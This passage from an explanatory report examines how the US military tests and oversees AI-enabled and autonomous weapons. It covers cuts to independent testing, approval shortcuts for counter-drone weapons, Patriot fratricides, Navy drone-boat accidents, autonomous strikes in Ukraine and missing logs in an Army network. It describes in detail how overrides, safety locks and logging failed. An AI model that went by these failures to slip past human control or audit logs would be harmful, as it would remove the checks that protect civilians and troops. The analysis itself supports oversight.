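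The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counted 99 programmes removed from the list and highlighted the loss of oversight of operational testing for the Army's new rifle.

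Coverage is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding. Only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the list in February 2026. DOT&E staff told the auditors that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The Army might well use it for a cheap vehicle-hunting drone that it wanted quickly.

Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, said 30 people could not do all the work the law requires, CBS News reported. Congress later required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to fulfil its duties. The lawmakers who signed the August 2026 letter argued that the audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement, and asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. The Pentagon had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation affected testing, and had still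 not provided this information by May 2026.

The audit found an increased risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening. That is only mildly reassuring, since finding such faults was the office's job. The audit also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Hegseth has defended the wider policy by saying he wants to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This makes sense if the acquisition risk is wasting money on a failed prototype. But a drone that attacks the wrong vehicles is an operational risk, and testing is one of the main ways to reduce it.

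### The first annual report after the cuts

DOT&E sent its next annual report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), to Congress on 13 March 2026. According to the report, the office approved 87 test plans and published 28 evaluations of systems in fiscal year 2025. It judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 cases, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four, proportions similar to those of the previous nine years. The fiscal year ended four months after the order, so much of this testing probably took place before the cuts.

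Testing was inadequate partly because the services fielded systems early, without operational tests. In ten of the 28 evaluations, the office had too little data from early testing or fielding for a full assessment. It could rate the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. This sample is too small to show that weapons are getting worse.

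The public report contains little about AI. It has no chapter on Project Maven or on the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. Their absence does not prove that nobody tested them, because the results may be classified or the programmes may have had nothing to report that year. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter calls for more expertise in software integration and data analysis to quantify the risks of AI-enabled systems. It also recommends simulated test ranges for autonomous systems and promises a study of the gaps in expertise after the recent workforce cuts.

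By 31 July 2026 the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any report that is classified or otherwise restricted. The lawmakers argue that Congress also intended the public to see that version. While the reports are offline, outsiders lack their most convenient way to compare testing before and after the cuts.

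### Why 30 successful engagements prove little

Suppose testers send the vehicle-hunting drone on 30 engagements and it never attacks the wrong vehicle. That is an expensive test, and the result sounds impressive. To see how much it proves, let *p* be the drone's true rate of wrong attacks. As in the calculation for the safety standard, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

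(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For 30 trials the bound is about 10%, or 9.5% without the approximation. The test result is therefore consistent with a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle about 95 times in 1,000 engagements.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a drone with a 1% failure rate passes |
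|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

If the drone attacks just one wrong vehicle in 30 engagements, the upper bound rises to about 15%. Programme staff may then want to dismiss the failure as a fault in the test. An independent office is useful here because somebody without a stake in the programme has to decide whether the failure counts.

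The bound also applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. If 27 of the 30 engagements took place in open desert and three in towns, only three trials provide direct evidence about towns, and the upper bound for towns is 63%. Repeating nearly the same scenario adds less information than the formula assumes, because the trials are not independent.

Retraining causes a similar problem because the earlier trials measured a different model. The test manual warns that even the same training data can produce different models on different runs. The old results still give some indication of how the new model will behave, but testers cannot add 30 new trials to 300 old ones and claim the bound for 330.

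Instead of flying the drone 3,000 times, testers can choose the most revealing conditions, seek out cases likely to fool the model and run many more trials in simulation. Testing with deliberately difficult cases finds faults quickly but does not measure how often those faults will occur in ordinary use. Simulations have to match reality, and checking that they do takes money and staff. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

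### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The reuse of old test results became official policy for one kind of weapon in autumn 2026. In late September Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the use of systems that detect and stop drones. Its main provisions appear in a Pentagon release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted:

- Officials must use relevant earlier test data, approvals and risk controls to speed up comparable decisions.
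- The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials must use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk.
- If an official does not act within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the defense secretary's office.
- Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information.

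Hegseth later issued a corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the correction removed references to a deputy general counsel for the new unmanned systems office, including that lawyer's part in a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work. Vincent reported no change to the rules on test data or safety reviews.

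Much of the memorandum is reasonable. Two bases that buy the same jammer for the same purpose should not each spend months reviewing it. An interim approval can limit a weapon to certain hours or areas while tests continue. A decision that misses the 30-day deadline moves to a higher level and is not approved automatically.

The weak point is the judgement that two cases are comparable. Suppose a gun that finds and shoots down drones passes its tests at a desert base, and an official approves it for a base near a city. The surroundings now include police helicopters, light aircraft and people under the falling debris, and the desert trials provide little evidence about those hazards. Software updates require the same kind of judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a retrained model is a "material change", a term the release does not define.

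The paperwork also favours approval. Officials must send the task force a written justification for any denial, and under the memorandum they must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The release includes no matching duty to record the risk of acting too soon. This matters more for jammers and some supervised defensive weapons, because the Pentagon's directive exempts them from senior review and the service's own safety review may be the main check on them.

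### When delay costs lives

If drones are attacking a base, troops may die while a useful defence awaits approval. Suppose that drones kill two people there each month and that a new gun would save one of them. Three people would then die during a three-month review whom the gun would have saved. Suppose also that the gun has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would eventually bring down an aircraft with 100 people aboard, and that the review has an even chance of finding it. On average, the review would save 2.5 lives (0.05 × 0.5 × 100), slightly fewer than the three lost to the delay.

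These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer. At a base where intruding drones photograph the site but attack nobody, the delay leads to few deaths and the review is clearly worthwhile. Much of the recent concern about American bases involves suspected surveillance, so the wartime argument is weaker there than at a base under attack. The calculation also needs an estimate of the chance of a hidden fault, which is the kind of estimate testing provides.

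The Pentagon can shorten the time spent waiting for officials, as distinct from the time spent testing, without losing any evidence about the weapon. It can also relax some test procedures when nobody is on board. The think tank CNAS (2025) argued that test safety policies should take account of the different risk to human life from uncrewed systems. Losing a prototype drone over an empty range is mainly a financial loss, so it makes sense to let testers take more risks there. This does not justify testing the drone less before sending it near civilians.

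### A command that would test its own drones

The Pentagon is also considering moving test authority closer to the people who field autonomous systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a memo ordering a portfolio office for unmanned systems. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and set up Project Agincourt to design it. The office leads the project and is to prototype a weapons-buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

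The National Law Review associates the portfolio office with technology development and developmental testing. A separate joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment, so the organisation that deploys a drone would also test whether it is ready. The Senate committee's defence bill, which Congress has not passed, would similarly authorise a robotics command with its own budget and operational test authority.

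It helps to involve users in testing because they know which terrain and enemy tactics matter and can report a fault to the engineers the same day. A command that loses drones to jamming every week may test more realistically than a distant agency. But a commander whose mission is to field large numbers of drones quickly has a reason to accept 30 clean engagements as enough. DOT&E would keep its legal duties towards major programmes, but many cheap drones might never reach the cost threshold, so the office would oversee them only if it chose to put them on its list.

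The plans remain unsettled. The National Law Review considers that the president could create the command under existing law, but that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A memo of 30 November set the next deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
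| 4 December 2026 | Send implementation guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on powers to buy equipment and act like a military service |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president the Pentagon's choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

None of the reported tasks concerns independent testing. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate, so the command could take shape before lawmakers decide who should test its weapons. Lawmakers could raise the question in the talks due by the end of December. One workable division would let the command run the trials while DOT&E keeps the independent test data and writes the evaluation.

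## Manual override and loss of contact: Patriot missiles, naval drone boats and drones in Ukraine

Even a well-tested weapon will sometimes head for the wrong target. Manual override and fallback modes are meant to stop it, and much of the public evidence about these safeguards comes from cases in which people died or narrowly escaped.

### What a machine does when its link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what an uncrewed system will do if it loses contact. Each of the five main options is safe in some places and dangerous in others.

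| Fallback mode | Where it suits | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | An empty range or closed stretch of water | Other traffic may hit it, and an aircraft eventually runs out of fuel |
| Return to base | A clear route with working navigation | Jamming may also affect navigation, and a live warhead comes back over friendly troops |
| Continue the task | A task where little can change | People may move into danger after the last order |
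| Shut down | A ground vehicle away from traffic | A boat drifts and an aircraft falls |
| Destroy itself | Open sea or desert | Debris may hit people, and the log may be lost |

An uncrewed machine that holds its position can be a hazard, even though this looks like the most cautious choice. In August 2024 a small uncrewed research boat was holding its position on Lake Erie, on a route that larger pleasure boats use. Its pilot was working from home, with the boat's cameras turned off. A 45-foot motorboat hit it at about 20 knots, and the impact threw the motorboat's operator to the deck. US accident investigators concluded that nobody had adequately monitored the research boat in its "hold mode", according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. The research boat still had its link, but if a vessel had lost contact, nobody ashore could move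 it out of the way.

An automatic return can fail too. In August 2021 a control workstation locked up during the flight of an RQ-4B, a large US Air Force surveillance drone, and the drone had to fly home on a preprogrammed route. It did not descend as planned and crashed into a field in North Dakota. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* attributes the crash to the pilot, who failed to cut the ground station's communications with the drone before it began its approach. The fallback mode therefore still depended on the pilot acting in time, just after the workstation had failed.

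The vehicle-hunting drone's best response to losing contact changes during the flight. It could turn back over friendly territory or come down in open ground over the search area. In the last two seconds before impact, swerving away from a tank might send it into a house. Designers could program a different response for each phase, but testers would then have to try all of them under jamming. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves the choice of response open.

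A manual override takes time, so it can fail even while the link is working. An operator who needs 20 seconds to notice an error, 15 to decide and five to send the command will be too late to stop a mistake that unfolds over half a minute. Poor information makes errors harder to notice, and poor training makes operators slower or less willing to act.

### How a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado

The Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and identification is harder. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than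 35 years' experience of such systems, recalls that the Army originally advised against using the automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against ballistic missiles that left too little time for people to control each step.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March, the second of a pair. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reconstructed what happened:

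1. Ground crew checked the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system before the flight and found it working. IFF replies to a radio query with a code that marks the aircraft as friendly.
2. The system developed a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. On the way back the airmen checked their switches, which were set correctly.
3. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars.
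4. The battery's screen showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at the soldiers. They queried its IFF and got no reply.
5. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They launched, and the missile killed both airmen.

A person therefore made the decision, but mostly on the basis of the software's output. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. The soldiers had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery, and they lacked the wider picture of air traffic. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the other Tornado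 had working IFF. If the soldiers had known that the two aircraft were flying as a pair, they would have been more likely to override the software.

The Patriot crew could have waited, and investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

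The airmen had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that IFF had failed. The head of the RAF's Strike Command therefore recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The inquiry also recommended closer coordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations in the airspace.

### The order that fired a missile

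After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley reports that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. This was in effect an authorisation gate, because the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready status.

The safeguard failed on 2 April 2003, when US Patriot missiles shot down a Navy jet. A Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming missile to its command centre, and then a second battery did too. According to Central Command's summary, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone more confident, but both batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile.

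The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 on its way back to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

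Accounts differ on what the operators had detected. Central Command concluded that they had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley believes that radar interference had created a track where nothing was flying, and that the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 when it searched for a target. Accounts also differ on the order to fire. The Post says the command centre ordered a launch. The investigation report, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a repost of an NBC story, refers to an order to bring the battery to "launch status". That wording fits Hawley's version better. The report adds that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but the public summary does not explain how.

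Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considers that recommendation hindsight. White's father said in interviews in 2003 that his son saw the two launches and tried to escape, but the missiles reached the aircraft in less than ten seconds. Few people could recognise a mistake they had just made and reverse it in that time. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

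The standby rule failed because the director took "ready" to mean that a decision was still to come, but with the battery in automatic mode, the order removed the last obstacle to firing. A separate command to fire would have preserved the second look, but it would also have taken more time, which matters against a real ballistic missile.

### Fixing the override without losing the defence

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and one probably did. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

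With that many friendly flights, even very accurate software can produce a large share of false alarms. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be wrong. Training crews to trust the software made sense for a mass missile attack, but much less when so many friendly aircraft were flying.

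The board recommended more operator control, better sharing of data between air defence systems and safe return corridors for aircraft. It also wanted the Pentagon to repair the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. The board was puzzled that such a familiar fault had never received enough support to be fixed properly. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. An Army investigator later said the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

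The Air Force immediately took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission. Luckily, the units had no more ballistic missiles to intercept in that war. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot fire in 2017.

The Army also added oversight to its engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such weapons without defining it clearly. Hawley found that in practice this could mean little more than having someone at the controls. He considers Patriot a "de facto fully automated system"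 in any mode if its crew is poorly trained.

The identification problem recurred in December 2024, when the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. After a shift change, the new operators did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* recounts that the ship's group had been under attack from Yemen's Houthi forces and had just shot down two cruise missiles and two drones. This time the fault was on the ship that fired, and a good handover between shifts could have revealed it.

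### The drone boats of 2025

The US Navy's accidents with drone boats happened during tests that involved no enemy or warhead. On 23 June 2025, crews were towing several uncrewed boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California to test software for operating the boats autonomously. The most detailed account is an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

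The plan was for the boats' engines to stay in neutral and their autonomy software to stay off until they were well out to sea, and a safety lock prevented the software from starting. An operator on the dock mistakenly disabled one boat's lock with a remote command. The software then tried to keep 80 metres away from every other object, which was impossible on a short tow rope. The boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until it capsized the towboat and threw its captain into the water.

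Someone on the water could see the danger immediately, but the available controls were elsewhere and the captain had no means of taking over. The drone boat turned back towards the captain at speed, and another towboat's captain steered between them. A third towboat completed the rescue about three minutes after the trouble began.

DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a spokesperson for the Navy command involved, who said the unmanned boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy command halted the activity for a safety stand-down and added procedures, but did not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent the signal. L3Harris, which made the software, told Manson that the operator did not work for the company.

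Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. These remedies are better than a reminder to be careful, and the Pentagon's system safety standard ranks them above training. The mode display also addresses the confusion that led to White's death 22 years earlier.

A few weeks later, during another test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Jeans, who broke the story for Reuters in August 2025, obtained videos of the crash. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

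A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents were caused by software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that controlled them. The Navy declined to comment on the causes, so this explanation depends on an anonymous source. There is no public account of whether anyone tried to stop the moving boat in the collision. A stopped boat is safe only if every other vessel detects and avoids it, so testers need to try fallback modes on the whole group of boats.

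The accidents affected the programme. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The Navy placed the unit that bought its drone boats under review because of a series of setbacks, having already dismissed the unit's admiral over a separate complaint. By April 2026 a new office was in charge and had cancelled an earlier competition for medium-sized drone boats. In their written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) explained that the Navy wanted boats faster than government-funded prototyping could supply them.

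Companies now have to demonstrate their boats at sea. The U.S. Navy (2026) chose seven competitors in May, including Saronic, and will pay $15 million to each company whose boat passes. Those companies can then receive production contracts without further competition. Gassler and Trinque did not mention the 2025 accidents or say whether the demonstrations would include a lost link or an emergency stop. The Navy should require both, because companies otherwise have a strong incentive to optimise their boats for a smooth voyage.

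The boats have begun to carry explosives. In July 2026 a Navy unit put a live warhead on a boat of the type that had capsized the towboat and drove it into a decommissioned ship. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that the boat worked as designed, and that US forces had used a Saronic boat in combat several days earlier. One hit on a large target is weak evidence that the boat is reliable, and it doesn't show that a crew could have called off the attack. If the June 2025 error happened again on a boat with a warhead, a rescuer could not safely steer into its path.

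### Jamming and the last stage of an attack

In Ukraine, drones routinely lose contact with their operators during attacks. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Armies can respond by steering drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, by letting drones relay each other's signals, or by having onboard software make more of the decisions.

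The usual form is last-mile autonomy. An operator finds a target and selects it on a screen, and the software follows it for the final seconds. If jamming cuts the link, this fallback mode continues the attack on the target the operator chose. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone would generally be semi-autonomous.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. In tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said a human decides when to use the technology. Its figures cover only successful strikes, so they do not show how often drones hit something else.

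At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. If jamming cuts the link at the start of that run and a bus then pulls in front of the target vehicle, nobody can abort the attack. The risk is limited because the operator saw the target and its surroundings less than half a minute earlier. A drone that searches for its own target may find one somewhere no operator has looked.

Armies have strong reasons to take that further step. A drone with no radio link has no signal that the enemy can jam or use to locate its pilot. The technology is also cheap. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a last-mile module from $150 and says it makes drones two to five times as likely to hit their targets. Semafor reported in June 2026 that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose targets themselves when Russian jamming prevented direct control.

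Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The test reportedly killed two Russian soldiers and was not repeated. Such an order would be unlawful anywhere civilians might still be present, because it does not instruct the drones to spare them.

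Russia had an earlier autonomous drone, the V2U, which can select targets. It navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, as International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia wanted to rely less on satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

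On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting radio signals. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Three people died of their injuries: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

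In the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that the drone's software had chosen its exact target near the station, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The evidence came from this wreckage and from other drones recovered in the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Ukrainian officials said their Nvidia minicomputers were unencrypted, so specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the types of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, a consumer product, but the account of the code depends on Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined it.

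It is less clear that autonomous targeting caused the deaths. The Insider reported in its summary of the investigation that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station. A drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same building. A pilot with a video link might have avoided it, or seen the people and turned away, but could also have chosen to attack.

Piloted drones do not guarantee civilian safety. UN monitors recorded 437 civilian deaths in Ukraine that July, including 111 from short-range drones, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). The three deaths in the Zaporizhzhia strike were less than 1% of the month's total. The strike matters mainly because armies could produce such drones in large numbers without needing a pilot for each one.

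Some experts told the Times that weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. This could save lives, but only if designers program the weapons to recognise people and break off the attack. The reported code listed targets, and nobody has described a matching list of things to avoid.

The laws of war required Russia to distinguish civilian objects from military targets, and as a party to Additional Protocol I it also had to review new weapons. No treaty specifically required a link to an operator, an override or a safe stop, and the measures on deactivation under discussion in Geneva were not binding. Even a perfect override might not have helped, because an operator who intends to hit a petrol station has no reason to call off the attack. Ukrainian air defence officials say that Russia has deliberately aimed these test drones at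 petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres.

Enforcing a rule against such drones would also be difficult because, as Panwar warned, the autonomy is in the software. If Russia encrypts the next module, investigators may have little evidence of autonomy except the missing antennas. That evidence would be inconclusive, because a drone that only flies to preset coordinates does not need antennas either.

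## The US Army's command network of 2025: missing logs and access controls

Ukrainian specialists could work out how the Zaporizhzhia drone picked its target because its computer was unencrypted. An armed force investigating its own systems needs a more dependable record, which logging is meant to provide. In September 2025 a US Army official warned that the prototype of a major new battlefield network did not log what its users did.

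### What a useful log holds

An ordinary software log shows who signed in and which files they opened. For the target-recommendation program, an investigator also needs to know what the model received, what it produced and what the commander saw. The invented record below covers one recommendation, in which the program mistakes a clinic for a command post.

| Field | Sample entry | What an investigator could not tell without it |
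|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Two drone images and one intercepted radio call, with links to stored copies | Whether the data were wrong or the model misread good data |
| Model version | Version 4.2, retrained on 3 May | Whether the latest update caused the error, and which other recommendations it affected |
| Output and confidence | Command post 0.81, clinic 0.12 | Whether the model had registered any doubt |
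| Display | "Command post", third of 40 targets; no second label | Whether the commander could have seen that doubt |
| Operator's actions | Officer 22 opened one image for six seconds, then approved | Who approved the target, and how much evidence that person opened |
| Time stamps | Output 09:20:05, display 09:20:41, approval 09:20:50 | Whether a warning sent at 09:20:45 arrived before the approval |
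| Protection against alteration | A code computed from this record and the one before it | Whether somebody changed the record after the strike |

In this example the model gave the clinic a score of 0.12, but the screen showed only the top label. Retraining the model might not help, because part of the fault is in the display. An investigator would need both the score and the displayed label to discover that.

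The log must identify the exact inputs and model version because even similar inputs or versions may produce different results. In its guidebook on developmental testing of AI, the Department of Defense (2025) notes that AI systems' configurations usually change quickly. If the program used a language model, the written instructions given to the model, called prompts, would also be inputs. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, Pentagon guidance on AI coding tools, advises teams to log prompts, outputs and the actions of AI agents.

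Confidence scores become more useful as records accumulate. If a program logged 1,000 recommendations with scores near 0.8 but later checks showed that only 600 were correct, its scores would be too high, and commanders could learn this before a strike went wrong.

The code in the last row is a hash, a short string computed from a record's contents. Changing the record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next record. Someone who controlled the entire log could recompute every hash, so a second copy of the log should be kept on a machine where the unit cannot edit it.

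### The memo of 5 September 2025

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control network, or NGC2, is meant to replace separate systems for managing artillery, supplies and airspace. It connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army expects the network's data layer to share tactical information partly through AI and machine-learning services. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril a contract of about $100 million for a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners.

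Most of NGC2 is decision support, but it is used alongside weapons. A 30 September 2025 article on Anduril's website described soldiers in Colorado firing 26 live howitzer missions during a test of the system.

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer (CIO) and the authorising official for the prototype, signed the memo. Pomerleau revealed the memo in the Breaking Defense story *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report by Stone (2025), gives the fullest account of its findings.

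The network lacked role-based access control, which ties permissions to a person's job, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance or need. The network also had no logging to track what users did.

The network also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more, still under review, each had over 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessment. Those vulnerabilities may include many minor faults, so the higher counts are weaker evidence than the 25 high-severity flaws.

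Chiulli concluded that an adversary could probably gain "persistent undetectable access", and that the Army should treat the network as "very high risk". This judgement is about cybersecurity and does not correspond to a tier in Shanahan's hierarchy or a risk level in the system safety standard.

The missing access controls and missing logs compounded each other. Suppose an officer with no role in targeting changed the entry that marked a building as a clinic. Access controls should have prevented the change, and a log should have exposed it. Without either, an investigator might later blame the model for an error that a person had introduced.

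### The replies and the repairs

Anduril said the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said the memo identified no vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. That may well be true, since the published counts are for other companies' applications, but a platform can lack a log even if its code has no vulnerabilities.

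Leonel Garciga, then the Army's CIO and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters on 3 October that the teams had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. Garciga thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. According to dev.ua, the Army said its repairs had allowed an exercise called Ivy Sting to go ahead without delay on 15 September, ten days after the memo.

The replies published by Reuters do not give the date when logging began or describe what the log records. Engineers cannot recreate records that never existed, even after repairing the flaw, so if someone copied secret data in August 2025, the Army would have to look for traces elsewhere.

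Later tests were larger, and some examined security. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the 4th Infantry Division met 11 of 13 critical objectives in the third Ivy Sting exercise. After an event in January and February 2026, the Army's test command judged the communications equipment resilient but acknowledged that the event had not fully stressed it. GAO reports that the command left a review of system vulnerabilities to future tests. A U.S. Army release says the division practised fighting through cyber and electromagnetic attacks in May.

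The largest test took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, with about 10,000 participants. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Army officials said every application now undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the network. Monitoring tools had recently detected odd behaviour in one application and isolated it automatically. This is the best public sign of improvement, because in 2025 Chiulli complained that the Army lacked the visibility to secure the platform. But it concerns software behaviour and gives little indication of whether the Army can now trace what each user does.

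Reliability remained uneven. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) describes overheated equipment, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that did not show all the data soldiers needed. Some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets, which gave them a fallback if the network failed. The published accounts do not describe anyone trying to reconstruct a decision from the logs, although this would be an easy and convincing way to test the logging repair.

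In October 2026, Anduril won a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the network to more units, starting with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

### A failed safeguard or a working check?

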